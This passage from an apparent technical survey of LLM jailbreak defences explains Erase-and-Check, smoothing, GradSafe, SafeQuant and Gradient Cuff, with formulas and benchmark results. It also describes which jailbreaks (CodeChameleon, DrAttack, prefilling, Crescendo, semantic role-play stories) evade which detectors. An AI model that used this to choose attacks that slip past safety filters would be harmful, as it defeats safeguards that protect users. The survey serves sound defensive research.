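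The learned choice combined the strongest protection in the table with little loss of quality, because the network mostly chose summaries and reformatting for attacks and spelling or tense changes for harmless prompts. It must therefore have learned to tell the two apart. Part of the defence's strength comes from this learned detection, which may depend on future attacks resembling those in the training data. The network was trained on examples of GCG and PAIR but not AutoDAN. It did generalise to AutoDAN, but that was the attack on which it improved least over plain summarising.

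Ji and colleagues also used the rewrites to study why GCG works. They had Vicuna paraphrase 100 GCG prompts and found that 83 of the paraphrases turned the suffix into a readable instruction. Twenty-five of these instructions were to use a particular format, such as a poem, and 23 were to write in the style of computer code. Others were to change the tone, adopt a role or use another language. The suffix vanished in only 17 of the paraphrases. ChatGPT, by contrast, had ignored the suffix in most of the prompts that Jain and colleagues gave it.

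The paraphrases were probably more than guesswork. In a further test, people saw Vicuna's answer to a GCG prompt alongside two paraphrases of attacks on the same request, and picked the one that matched the answer. They were right 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. Text that looks like noise to a person can therefore mean something to the model, at least to Vicuna, which both answered and paraphrased the prompts. This makes suffix attacks less distinct from semantic jailbreaks than they look. Paraphrasing still stopped most GCG attacks in Ji and colleagues' test, so in many cases the instruction must have stopped working once it was in plain English.

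### Self-Denoised Smoothing

*Breaking the Assumptions* describes Self-Denoised Smoothing as a method that hides a random share of the tokens in each of several copies of the prompt, asks the protected model to fill the gaps so that the text reads fluently, and takes a vote over the repaired copies. If it hides too many tokens for the model to fill the gaps, it deletes the gaps instead.

A gap in a GCG suffix has no sensible context, so the model is likely to fill it with something more ordinary than the original token. In a plain sentence such as "Could you write a short [gap] about a dog who [gap] the sea?", almost any natural choice gives a usable request. A jailbreak that tells a story is also easy to fill in, because the visible words determine most of the missing ones, so a model that is good at filling gaps will restore the attack too.

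The method's certificate applies only to classifying the sentiment of film reviews or the topic of news articles, where it limits how far an attacker can change the output by replacing a few words. For jailbreaks, the only evidence is measured success rates against GCG and PAIR. Semantic Smoothing has no certificate.

### Erase-and-Check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) takes a different approach, using altered prompts only for safety checks, so the protected model never answers them. Its method, Erase-and-Check, creates shortened versions of the prompt and passes them, along with the whole prompt, to a safety filter, a separate program that labels text as harmful or safe. If the filter flags any version, Erase-and-Check blocks the prompt.

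In its simplest form, the method deals with suffixes. The operator chooses a maximum length $d$, and the program removes one token from the end, then two, and so on up to $d$. The guarantee for this form takes four steps to prove:

1. Let $P$ be a harmful request that the filter flags when it sees the request alone.
2. An attacker adds a suffix of $l$ tokens, where $l$ is no greater than $d$.
3. Erase-and-Check removes every number of tokens from 1 to $d$. One of these numbers is $l$, and removing $l$ tokens leaves exactly $P$.
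4. The filter flags $P$, so Erase-and-Check blocks the prompt.

The proof does not depend on the suffix's content or on how the attacker found it, so it holds for GCG, any better optimiser and suffixes in fluent English, as long as the suffix is short enough. It also holds for a randomised filter. If such a filter flags $P$ with probability 0.9, Erase-and-Check blocks the attacked prompt with probability at least 0.9. Over a set of harmful requests, the detection rate under attack is therefore at least as high as the filter's detection rate on the same requests without an attack.

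Kumar and colleagues calculated this "certified accuracy" by giving the filter plain harmful requests from AdvBench and counting how many it flagged, so they did not have to run any attacks. Llama 2, which they asked to classify each text, flagged 92% of 520 requests. The guarantee does not cover the other 8%, which the filter missed even without any disguise.

Their other filter was DistilBERT, a small language model that they trained on 400 harmful requests and on harmless prompts written by ChatGPT. *Breaking the Assumptions* gives the filter's certified accuracy as 99%, while Kumar and colleagues report that it flagged all 120 requests they had held back for testing. The difference hardly matters, because even a perfect score on 120 requests is compatible with a true rate of about 97.5%. The test requests also came from the same collection as the training examples, and a filter may do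 worse on requests phrased differently.

Like any detection rate, certified accuracy means little without the false refusal rate. Checking more versions of a prompt cannot lower certified accuracy, but each extra check is another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake.

### Why Erase-and-Check does not vote

*Breaking the Assumptions* describes Erase-and-Check as taking a majority vote, but Kumar and colleagues' procedure rejects a prompt if the filter flags even one version of it. The guarantee depends on this rule. Suppose the suffix has 20 tokens and $d$ is also 20. The filter checks 21 texts, and only the last is the clean request. A capable attacker might get the filter to pass the other 20, which still contain some of the attacker's tokens, and a majority vote would then let the attack through.

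Kumar and colleagues proved that a voting version could never certify a suffix longer than half of $d$. The limit would often be lower, because the certified length must also be smaller than the number of texts the filter flags among the clean request and its shortened versions. A request that has lost its last few words may no longer look harmful.

This rule is harder to apply in SmoothLLM, which judges the model's answers to edited copies of the prompt. The model may refuse a copy only because the edits garbled it. Erase-and-Check can act on a single result because one of the texts it checks is exactly the original request.

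### How many checks the guarantee needs

An attacker might put the added text somewhere other than at the end. Kumar and colleagues extended the method to a single block inserted anywhere in the prompt, and to separate tokens scattered through it. The same proof works in each case, since one of the erasures must remove exactly what the attacker added. But because the added text could be anywhere, the program has to try every possible erasure. The table gives the number of checks for a prompt of 50 tokens, including a check of the whole prompt.

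| What the attacker may add | Calculation | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| A suffix of up to 20 tokens | 1 + 20 | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 1 + (50 + 49 + … + 31) | 811 |
| Up to three scattered tokens | 1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 | 20,876 |

In the middle row, a block of one token can start in 50 places, a block of two in 49, and a block of 20 in 31. The last row counts the ways to choose one, two or three tokens out of 50. Covering six scattered tokens would take more than 18 million checks, and covering 20 would take more than 100 trillion. These counts are for a prompt of 50 tokens, which is quite short. Covering several inserted blocks also takes many checks, because each additional block multiplies the number by roughly $n \times d$ in a prompt of $n$ tokens.

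The most general form therefore guarantees protection against only a few tokens. This limit may not matter much for the attacks of 2023, since Kumar and colleagues knew of none that scattered their tokens this way. The suffix form needs 21 checks to cover the 20-token suffixes that GCG normally produces.

They also tried three shortcuts without the guarantee. To test these, they adapted GCG to attack the DistilBERT filter itself. Without any erasing, 20-token suffixes got every harmful request past the filter.

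- RandEC checks a random sample of the shortened versions. With 30% of them, it caught more than 90% of the attacks.
- GreedyEC repeatedly deletes whichever token's removal makes the text look most harmful to the filter. After nine deletions, it caught more than 94%.
- GradEC uses the filter's gradients to search for the tokens to delete. After 100 rounds of searching, it caught 76%.

RandEC performs better than the proof alone suggests. With a 20-token suffix, a 30% sample includes the clean request only about 30% of the time. The filter must often have detected the request while part of the suffix was still attached, so these attacks were fragile as well as localised.

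### Why semantic jailbreaks fall outside both guarantees

Suppose a prompt describes a village cut off by snow and asks what advice a locksmith who lives there would give a neighbour about opening other people's doors. Changing one letter in ten makes the story harder to read but leaves its meaning intact. If the prompt has 1,000 characters, SmoothLLM changes 100 of them in each copy. If it takes 300 changes to make the attack fail, no copy has enough changes to stop it. The value of $\alpha$ is then 0, and the formula gives the defence a success probability of 0, however many copies are used in the vote.

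Erase-and-Check fares no better with this prompt. Deleting the last 20 tokens, or a block elsewhere, removes only part of the story. None of the shortened versions is a plain request for help with burglary, because the attacker never wrote one. The proof applies only when the original request $P$ is still present word for word among the added tokens. PAIR and similar attacks reword the request itself, and Kumar and colleagues leave such changes to future work.

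The boundary is partly a matter of definition. *Breaking the Assumptions* calls a jailbreak semantic only if its text is fluent and no short deletion would neutralise it, which excludes localised attacks. Some prompts lie in between. A long story followed by a plainly worded harmful request contains a $P$, and Erase-and-Check would find it if $d$ were at least as long as the story. For a 300-token story, however, $d$ would have to be at least 300, and the filter would have to classify many more fragments of every harmless prompt correctly.

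Each guarantee gives a minimum rate at which the defence will stop attacks that meet a certain condition. A semantic jailbreak that gets through does not prove either guarantee false, because neither covers attacks outside its condition. The guarantees also don't imply that every attack outside those conditions will succeed.

A defence may also stop attacks that its certificate does not cover. Ji and colleagues found that Erase-and-Check reduced the success rate of PAIR on Vicuna from 100% to 10%, although they attribute its strong results partly to its tendency to flag harmless prompts. But *Breaking the Assumptions*, a 2026 audit of these defences, found that neither SmoothLLM nor Erase-and-Check made much difference to the average success rate of semantic jailbreaks. Only tests can show whether a defence stops attacks outside its certificate, and their results apply to the attacks and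 models tested.

When a prompt passes Erase-and-Check, the operator cannot tell whether the certificate applied to it. The prompt may be harmless, or it may contain a harmful request that the filter would have missed even without an attack. It may also contain an attack too long, too scattered or too thoroughly reworded for any erasure to undo.

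## Gradients over the model's weights: GradSafe and SafeQuant

GradSafe and SafeQuant place "Sure" after the prompt as the first word of the model's answer. Without generating any text, they run a forward and a backward pass to compute the gradient, which measures how the loss on "Sure" would change with the model's weights. Both assume that harmful prompts followed by "Sure" produce similar gradients and that harmless prompts do not.

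Safety training teaches a chat model to open its answer to a harmful request with a refusal, so "Sure" is an improbable opening. The gradient describes how the weights would have to change to make it more probable. Xie and colleagues conjecture that for harmful requests this change would disrupt the safety training. If so, the change should be much the same whether the user wants a bomb recipe or a fake news story, and the gradients should point in similar directions. After a request for a cake recipe, "Sure" is a natural opening, so making it more probable doesn't require undoing a refusal.

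### Comparing the directions of two gradients

GradSafe compares gradients by their cosine similarity, which for two vectors $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. Suppose a model had only two weights and the stored "unsafe" gradient was (3, 4), which has length 5. A new prompt with the gradient (4, 3) scores (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5), or 0.96, because the two gradients point in nearly the same direction. A prompt with the gradient (4, −3) is at right angles to the stored one and scores 0, and one with (−3, −4) points the opposite way and scores −1. The gradient (0.3, 0.4) is a tenth as long as the stored one but points in the same direction, so it scores 1, because cosine similarity ignores length.

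### How GradSafe selects its slices

Llama 2 7B has about seven billion weights, and most of them have little to do with refusing. Xie and colleagues therefore looked for the parts of the gradient on which harmful and harmless prompts differ most, in four steps:

1. They chose two harmful reference prompts (a request for fake news and a role-play jailbreak) and two harmless ones (a request for a cake recipe and one for a story about pets).
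2. They calculated the gradient of the loss on "Sure" for each prompt. A language model keeps its weights in matrices, so they cut each matrix of gradients into its rows and again into its columns, which gave 2,498,560 slices.
3. On each slice, they averaged the two harmful gradients to make a reference, then measured the cosine similarity of all four prompts to that reference.
4. They kept the slices on which the average similarity of the harmful prompts exceeded that of the harmless ones by more than 1.

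About 12% of the rows and 3.5% of the columns passed, or some 200,000 slices. A cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so a gap of more than 1 means the harmless prompts scored below zero on average. The requirement on the harmful prompts is weaker than it looks, because each gradient is compared with the average of itself and only one other gradient. Two equally long gradients at right angles would each have a similarity of 0.71 to their average. With only four prompts, some slices probably pass by chance.

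To check a new prompt $x$, GradSafe calculates its gradient with "Sure" and averages the similarities over the set $S$ of selected slices:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \cos\big(\nabla_s \mathcal{L}(x, \text{"Sure"}),\; g_s\big)$$

Here $\nabla_s \mathcal{L}$ is the part of the gradient that belongs to slice $s$, and $g_s$ is the stored reference for that slice. GradSafe flags the prompt if the score is above 0.25.

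Averaging gives every slice equal weight. An operator with labelled prompts can instead use GradSafe-Adapt, the trained variant, which feeds the similarities into a logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns a weight for each slice.

### Results on plain requests

Xie and colleagues tested GradSafe on XSTest and on ToxicChat, a set of prompts that people sent to a chatbot. They compared it with three commercial moderation services, with Llama Guard, and with GPT-4 and Llama 2, which they asked directly whether each prompt was safe.

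| Detector | ToxicChat detection rate | ToxicChat F1 | XSTest detection rate | XSTest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 14.5% | 0.246 | 43.0% | 0.577 |
| Perspective API | 14.8% | 0.238 | 33.0% | 0.473 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 63.4% | 0.594 | 70.0% | 0.686 |
| Llama Guard | 39.6% | 0.517 | 82.5% | 0.819 |
| Llama 2, asked directly | 82.2% | 0.373 | 99.0% | 0.672 |
| GPT-4, asked directly | 83.1% | 0.604 | 97.0% | 0.921 |
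| GradSafe | 66.7% | 0.707 | 95.0% | 0.900 |

The comparison with Llama 2 is the most informative because GradSafe used the same model. When Llama 2 was prompted to classify ToxicChat prompts directly, only 24% of the prompts it flagged as unsafe were actually unsafe, compared with 75% for GradSafe. The gradients evidently held information that the model's own classifications did not convey. GradSafe, with four reference prompts, also beat Llama Guard on both sets, although Meta had fine-tuned Llama Guard from Llama 2 7B on about 10,000 prompts and responses.

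Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Gradient-Controlled Decoding*, count 366 unsafe and 4,717 harmless prompts in the ToxicChat test set. Based on those counts, GradSafe caught 244 of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged about 80 harmless ones, a false refusal rate of 1.7%. The trained variant caught about 319 unsafe prompts but wrongly flagged nearly 200 harmless ones, so its F1 score was only slightly higher, at 0.725.

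The prompts in XSTest are plain requests, as are most of those in ToxicChat, which also includes some hand-written jailbreaks. The results therefore show that GradSafe can recognise openly harmful requests, which a well-aligned model would usually refuse anyway.

### Testing the premise

Xie and colleagues also ran several checks on why the method works, using AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Random scores would give an AUPRC equal to the share of unsafe prompts in the test set, which is 0.44 for XSTest. GradSafe reached 0.936 with the chat version of Llama 2 but only 0.574 with the pretrained version, which has had no safety training. This is good evidence that the signal comes from safety training, and it means GradSafe can't protect a model that has had none.

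A second check fits the premise less well. When Xie and colleagues replaced "Sure" with "I'm sorry", the AUPRC was still 0.914. The model would normally refuse a harmful prompt, so this opening doesn't conflict with its safety training. The researchers suggest that any explicit agreement or refusal engages the weights that control refusing. A neutral opening, "I", did much worse, at 0.687. The premise about "Sure" may therefore be too narrow, and the gradient may reflect how strongly a prompt triggers refusal behaviour, whether the answer starts by agreeing or refusing.

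GradSafe's performance also depends on comparing only selected slices of the gradients. When Xie and colleagues compared whole gradients instead, its AUPRC on ToxicChat fell from 0.755 to 0.633, about the same as Llama Guard's 0.635.

The choice of harmful reference prompts also affects the score. Pairs drawn at random from a pool of ten gave an average AUPRC of 0.911 on XSTest, with a standard deviation of 0.042, compared with 0.936 for the default pair. Using all ten gave 0.932. Changing the harmless prompts made almost no difference. An operator who picks two harmful prompts will therefore probably get a somewhat lower score than the published one, and would do better with more prompts.

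### Tests on disguised requests

Other researchers have since tested GradSafe on actual jailbreaks. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* applied a range of attacks to 417 harmful requests. GradSafe caught 97% of the unmodified requests. It caught 73% to 89% of the versions rewritten by TAP, depending on the model under attack, and 53% to 91% of those rewritten by PAIR. But it caught at most 26% of the prompts from DrAttack, which splits a request into innocent-looking parts, and none from CodeChameleon, which hides the request in an encoded programming task.

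Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, tested GradSafe on three newer models as a baseline for their own detector, which reads hidden activations. They set the threshold to give a 10% false refusal rate on XSTest. The table gives GradSafe's detection rate, not counting the model's own refusals. The figures in brackets show how often the attack failed with no defence.

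| Kind of prompt | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 99.4% (97.9%) | 88.1% (65.0%) | 100% (96.9%) |
| GCG | 17.7% (71.2%) | 36.7% (44.6%) | 76.4% (88.3%) |
| AutoDAN | 10.0% (55.6%) | 2.0% (3.2%) | 76.0% (54.4%) |
| Prefilling | 0% (24.8%) | 1.7% (15.0%) | 12.0% (39.8%) |

A prefilling attack starts the model's answer with words of agreement, much as GradSafe's own test does, and GradSafe almost never detected the attack. Hu, Wang and colleagues argue that GCG and prefilling attacks make "Sure" a natural next word for the model, and that this suppresses the resistance that GradSafe measures.

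The explanation is plausible but incomplete. A likelier "Sure" shortens the gradient, but cosine similarity ignores length, so the gradient's direction must also change. Perhaps the part related to refusing shrinks, so that other parts, which vary from prompt to prompt, determine the direction. The explanation also fits the results on Qwen poorly. GCG failed against the undefended model 71.2% of the time, yet GradSafe flagged only 17.7% of the prompts, so more than half of all the prompts failed as jailbreaks and still went unflagged. A suffix can apparently hide a request from GradSafe without making the model comply with it.

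Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, got better results for GradSafe on six older models, the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco. Its AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.92 against AutoDAN, and between 0.74 and 0.96 against a group of hand-written jailbreaks. The difference is probably due partly to the harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues used general dialogue and question sets, whereas XSTest consists largely of prompts designed to look suspicious, which forces a stricter threshold. AUROC also includes performance at thresholds that an operator would never use.

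### Conversations

Sheta and colleagues tested GradSafe on human-written multi-turn jailbreaks and found that it did worse with more context. On Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC against real harmless conversations was 0.81 when it scored each user message separately and took the highest score. The AUROC fell to 0.76 with windows of three messages and to 0.74 with all the messages joined together. The researchers attribute this to dilution, because each harmless message adds its own gradient and pulls the total away from the stored reference. Ordinary text similarly lowers the perplexity of a prompt with a strange suffix.

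Scoring messages one at a time does not help against Crescendo, an automated attack that starts with innocent questions and escalates gradually. Sheta and colleagues tested 149 successful Crescendo conversations. The AUROC was 0.50 for single messages, no better than chance, and 0.31 for windows of three, which means the attacks usually looked safer than ordinary conversations. The user's messages in these attacks were calm and formal, and the harmful material typically appeared in the model's replies, which the detector did not score. Real harmless conversations, by contrast, can include emotionally intense messages and ones that look like attacks. In a small pilot, a reference built from multi-turn attacks instead of single prompts did no better.

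*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* found the opposite, with GradSafe catching 97% of Crescendo attacks on two versions of GPT-4. That rate covers all the attacks, fewer than half of which had succeeded, while Sheta and colleagues kept only successful ones. When Sheta's team added 51 failed runs, for which they had only the original harmful request, the AUROC for single messages rose from 0.50 to 0.59. Including openly worded requests in a test will make Crescendo look easier to detect.

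GradSafe's performance also depends on the model. On Qwen2.5 7B, no setting in the test by Sheta and colleagues had an AUROC above 0.60, and joining all the messages worked best instead of worst. GradSafe does work on this model for single, plain requests. Hu, Wang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.94 on XSTest. An operator therefore cannot assume that a setting or threshold chosen for one model or kind of prompt will work on another.

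### Harm, topic or wording

A detector could do well on ToxicChat by recognising dangerous topics, without distinguishing a request for bomb-making instructions from a question about the history of bombs. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* tested for this by pairing each of its 417 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. GradSafe caught 97% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 12% of the harmless ones. The two rates would be about the same if the gradient depended on topic alone, so for plain requests it does track something close to harm.

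GradSafe can still make errors that neither a prompt's harmfulness nor its topic would predict. Chiniya and colleagues report that it flagged "How do I whittle a knife?" but not a version in which the user wants the knife to kill their sister. It would have flagged only the second prompt if it were detecting harm, and both if it were detecting any mention of knives. It also flagged questions about asking a roommate to move out and about how the US tax authority handles fraud. Chiniya and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the weaknesses of a rival method, and GradSafe missed only ten of the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, so its failure to flag the second whittling prompt is an exception. But the two whittling prompts share most of their words and received opposite verdicts, both wrong, so the rest of the wording must affect the gradient considerably.

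The disguised attack CodeChameleon, which changes the form of a request but not its goal, reduced GradSafe's detection rate from 97% to zero. This also suggests that the gradient tracks harm only when the wording makes it obvious to the model. If so, that would explain why GradSafe needs a model with safety training, and attacks that hide the harm from the model would often hide it from GradSafe too.

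### A second anchor

Chiniya and colleagues try to correct GradSafe's errors by calculating two gradients, one for "Sure" and one for "Sorry". Their detector flags a prompt only if both gradients are similar enough to their stored references, which come from ten harmful and ten harmless prompts. It then makes the model start its answer to the flagged prompt with a refusal such as "Sorry, I can't".

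SafeQuant's headline result is a 52% reduction in false positives compared with GradSafe, but this holds only on XSTest, where the number of harmless prompts flagged fell from 32 to 15 and the detection rate fell from 95% to 91%. On ToxicChat, false positives rose from about 79 to 129, while the detection rate rose from 66% to 73%.

If the first condition stays the same, adding a second cannot increase the number of flagged prompts. The new detector flagged more prompts on ToxicChat, so the condition on "Sure" must have become easier to meet, through a lower threshold or different references. Chiniya and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 score. They say in one place that they used the 20 reference prompts to choose them, and in another that they used curves from ToxicChat and XSTest. If they used the test sets, some of the improvement comes from tuning on them. The new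 detector also flags the harmless whittling question, so the second anchor did not remove the sensitivity to wording.

### How SafeQuant works

SafeQuant starts from the same loss on "Sure" but replaces the stored reference with a classifier trained on many labelled prompts. Padakandla and colleagues argue that a few reference prompts cannot represent the variety of jailbreaks. Their method has four stages:

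1. It takes the gradients from the last five transformer blocks, the layers of the model closest to its output, and stacks them into one large matrix.
2. For each neuron, it marks the 200 gradients with the largest absolute values as 1 and all the others as 0. This mask records where the large gradients are but discards their sizes and signs.
3. It divides the columns of the mask into 16 blocks and applies k-means clustering to each, which groups similar rows and replaces every group with its average. Twenty averages per block remain.
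4. It joins these averages into a single list of numbers and passes the list to a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary that best separates harmful from harmless examples.

For Llama 3 8B, whose gradient matrix has 4,096 columns, the list has 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 numbers. The mask discards the sign and size of each gradient, as an example with three weights shows. If the method kept only the gradient with the largest absolute value, (0.1, −5, 2) and (1, 9, −3) would both become (0, 1, 0). SafeQuant would then treat them as identical, while GradSafe would treat them as near opposites because their cosine similarity is about −0.99.

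K-means returns its groups in no fixed order, and the published description includes no step for matching them across prompts. The same position in the list could describe different groups for different prompts, which may add noise. Accuracy also varied widely with the number of clusters. On one dataset, it was 67% with ten clusters, 87% with 20 and 73% with 40.

### SafeQuant's results

Padakandla and colleagues compared SafeQuant with GradSafe on four datasets. They used Llama 2 7B for ToxicChat and XSTest, and Llama 3 8B for WildJailbreak and WordGame. WildJailbreak contains long prompts that use persuasion or fiction. They built WordGame from an existing attack that replaces the words that reveal a request's harmful intent with innocent ones and includes a key for decoding them. The last column shows results for a version of SafeQuant that keeps randomly chosen gradients instead of the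 largest.

| Dataset | GradSafe F1 | SafeQuant F1 | SafeQuant F1, random gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| XSTest | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| WordGame | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

GradSafe scored low on WordGame because it detected 14% of the prompts, which fits its poor results on other prompts with disguised wording. SafeQuant detected 78%. GradSafe did better on XSTest, where the requests are short and openly worded.

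They also measured attack success rates after applying GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN to prompts from the two jailbreak sets:

| Prompts and attack | No defence | GradSafe | SafeQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, GCG | 32% | 17% | 0% |
| WildJailbreak, PAIR | 35% | 15% | 5.5% |
| WildJailbreak, AutoDAN | 38% | 19% | 4.5% |
| WordGame, GCG | 100% | 5.3% | 0% |
| WordGame, PAIR | 100% | 83.4% | 5.9% |
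| WordGame, AutoDAN | 100% | 19.9% | 3.8% |

Some of GradSafe's figures are hard to reconcile. It missed 86% of the WordGame prompts in the first test, yet it stopped nearly 95% of them after GCG added a suffix. The suffix may make these prompts easier to detect on Llama 3, but Padakandla and colleagues do not discuss this.

### A trained detector against an untrained one

The comparison on WordGame and WildJailbreak gives SafeQuant an advantage. Padakandla and colleagues split each set at random, using 80% of the prompts to train SafeQuant and 20% to test it. WordGame has 1,200 prompts built on one template, so SafeQuant was trained on about 960 examples of the attack. GradSafe was given four prompts, none of them in that template. Padakandla and colleagues also chose SafeQuant's settings on WordGame and mention no separate set of prompts for this, so the choice of settings may have raised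 its score there further.

Padakandla and colleagues note that the harmful and harmless prompts in WildJailbreak differ considerably in their text. A classifier could therefore learn to separate them by style. On a test set of only 200 prompts, the version of SafeQuant with random gradients scored 0.84, against 0.85 for the full method. Nearly all of SafeQuant's lead over GradSafe on this set therefore seems to come from training rather than from the choice of gradients.

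WordGame is better evidence for the method. Its 600 harmful and 600 harmless prompts share a template, so recognising the template isn't enough to tell them apart, and here keeping the largest gradients raised the F1 score from 0.65 to 0.80. ToxicChat allows the fairest comparison, because GradSafe also has a trained variant there. SafeQuant scored 0.85 against that variant's 0.725, although part of the difference may be due to SafeQuant's support vector machine, which can learn more complicated boundaries than the variant's logistic regression. XSTest has no training set, and it is the only one of the four datasets on which SafeQuant lost.

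Padakandla and colleagues tested generalisation to "unseen attacks" by leaving out one category of harm at a time, such as malware or economic harm, and training on the rest. Accuracy on the missing category was 86–97% for WordGame and 95–98% for persuasive prompts from another collection. This shows that SafeQuant can apply what it has learned to a new subject, but the attack template was the same in training and testing. Leaving out a whole template would have been a closer test of how it handles newly invented ones. Training an ordinary text classifier on the same prompts would also have shown how much the gradients add beyond the prompts' wording.

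The independent tests described above all concern GradSafe. Other researchers would struggle to reproduce SafeQuant's strongest result exactly, because Padakandla and colleagues withheld their WordGame prompts for fear of misuse.

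## Gradients over the prompt: Gradient Cuff and Token Highlighter

Gradient Cuff and Token Highlighter calculate how a loss would change with the prompt's embeddings, whereas GradSafe and SafeQuant do this for the model's weights. Gradient Cuff blocks a prompt if small nudges to its embeddings greatly change how often the model refuses. Token Highlighter finds the tokens that most affect the probability of an agreeable answer and weakens them before the model responds, rather than blocking the prompt.

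### The premise of Gradient Cuff

Chat models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same model may answer a harmful request on one attempt and refuse it on the next. Hu and colleagues based Gradient Cuff on this variation. They assume that a small shift in the embeddings changes the chance of a refusal sharply near a jailbreak prompt but hardly at all near a harmless one. This is plausible because a jailbreak may only narrowly get a request past the model's safety training.

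To check, they shifted the embeddings of harmless prompts and GCG prompts by small amounts in two random directions and plotted how often the model did not refuse. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) describes the surface for harmless prompts as flat and close to 1, so the shifts rarely caused a refusal. The surface for GCG prompts was much steeper. The plots average over whole sets of prompts. All the attacks in them are suffix attacks, which earlier tests had already shown to be fragile, so the plots are weaker evidence about semantic jailbreaks.

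### Estimating the refusal loss and its slope

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model refuses a prompt $x$. The refusal loss is

$$\phi(x) = 1 - p(x)$$

Calculating $p(x)$ exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible refusal, so Gradient Cuff samples $N$ answers and searches each one for phrases such as "Sorry". If $Y_i$ is 1 when the $i$-th answer contains such a phrase and 0 when it does not, the estimate is

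$$f(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i$$

If three of ten answers are refusals, $f(x)$ is 0.7. This estimate is rough: with only ten answers, its standard error is about 0.14.

Backpropagation cannot pass through the yes-or-no keyword search or the random sampling of tokens. A tiny change in the embeddings usually leaves both results unchanged and occasionally flips them, so neither step provides a useful gradient. The underlying probability changes smoothly, but the sampled answers give only an estimate of it.

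Gradient Cuff therefore measures the slope by trial. It draws a vector $u$ of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, multiplies it by a small step $\mu$ (0.02 by default) and adds the result to the embedding of every token in the prompt. Then it samples $N$ new answers. Suppose none of the ten answers to the original prompt are refusals, but four of the ten answers to the nudged prompt are. The refusal loss falls from 1 to 0.6, so the slope in that direction is (0.6 − 1) / 0.02, or −20.

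One direction reveals little about a gradient with thousands of entries, so the method tries $P$ of them and combines the results:

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \frac{f(x + \mu u_i) - f(x)}{\mu}\, u_i$$

Here $x + \mu u_i$ stands for the prompt with every embedding shifted by $\mu u_i$. (The paper prints a plain sum, but its published results match an average over the $P$ directions.) For a small step, the fraction is close to $u_i \cdot \nabla\phi$, the slope of the true refusal loss in the direction $u_i$. The entries of $u_i$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The product of an entry with itself therefore averages 1, and its product with any other entry averages 0, which gives

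$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u \cdot \nabla\phi)\, u\big] = \nabla\phi$$

Over enough random directions, the estimate settles on the true gradient.

Because every token receives the same nudge, the method only has to explore the dimensions of a single embedding, of which there are 4,096 on Llama 2 7B. Nudging each token of a 60-token prompt independently would mean exploring 245,760 dimensions. However, the estimate cannot show which tokens make the slope steep.

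### What the theorem guarantees

Hu and colleagues prove that the error of this estimate is at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$, provided that the true gradient does not change too abruptly and $\mu$ is well chosen. Here $\delta$ shrinks roughly in line with $1/N + 1/P$, and $\epsilon$ in line with $1/\sqrt{P}$. More answers and more nudges therefore make the estimate more reliable.

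However, the theorem guarantees little at the default of ten nudges. The proof requires the permitted error $\epsilon$ to be larger than $\sqrt{9d/P}$ times the length of the true gradient, where $d$ is the size of an embedding and $P$ is the number of nudges. With $d$ at 4,096 and $P$ at 10, the permitted error is more than 60 times as long as the gradient. Reducing it to less than the gradient's length would take more than 36,000 nudges. The evidence that ten are enough for detection comes from the experiments.

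### The two stages

Gradient Cuff checks a prompt in two stages:

1. It samples $N$ answers to the unaltered prompt. If $f(x)$ is below 0.5, meaning that more than half the answers are refusals, it blocks the prompt.
2. Otherwise it nudges the prompt in $P$ random directions, samples $N$ answers each time and calculates the length of $g(x)$. If the length exceeds a threshold, it blocks the prompt.

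The first stage generates $N$ answers and the second generates $NP$, so a full check requires $N(P + 1)$. With the default $N = P = 10$, that is 110 answers, but a prompt that fails the first stage requires only 10. If a prompt passes both stages, the model receives the original prompt and may still refuse it.

The operator sets the threshold using harmless prompts. Suppose there are 1,000 of them and the operator accepts a false refusal rate of 5%, or 50 refusals. If the first stage blocks 8, the second may block 42 more, so the operator sorts the remaining prompts by gradient length and sets the threshold at the 43rd longest.

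For the same total number of answers, extra nudges improve detection more than extra answers per prompt. In one test, Hu and colleagues increased the total from 10 ($N = 5$, $P = 1$) to 40. Adding nudges raised the detection rate by 13.7 percentage points, while adding answers per prompt raised it by only 2.6.

### What the second stage measures

The second stage uses only the length of the estimated gradient, and at the default settings this is nearly the same as a simpler quantity. A vector of 4,096 standard normal numbers has a length of about 64, and ten such vectors are almost at right angles to one another. If $D$ is the root-mean-square change in $f$ over the ten nudges, Pythagoras' theorem gives

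$$\lVert g(x) \rVert \approx \frac{64}{0.02 \times \sqrt{10}}\, D \approx 1{,}012\, D$$

The score therefore measures how far a nudge typically moves the share of refusals. The published figures fit this approximation. On Llama 2, the median GCG prompt scored 1,013, about the maximum, which means that every nudge switched the answers from no refusals to all refusals, or the reverse.

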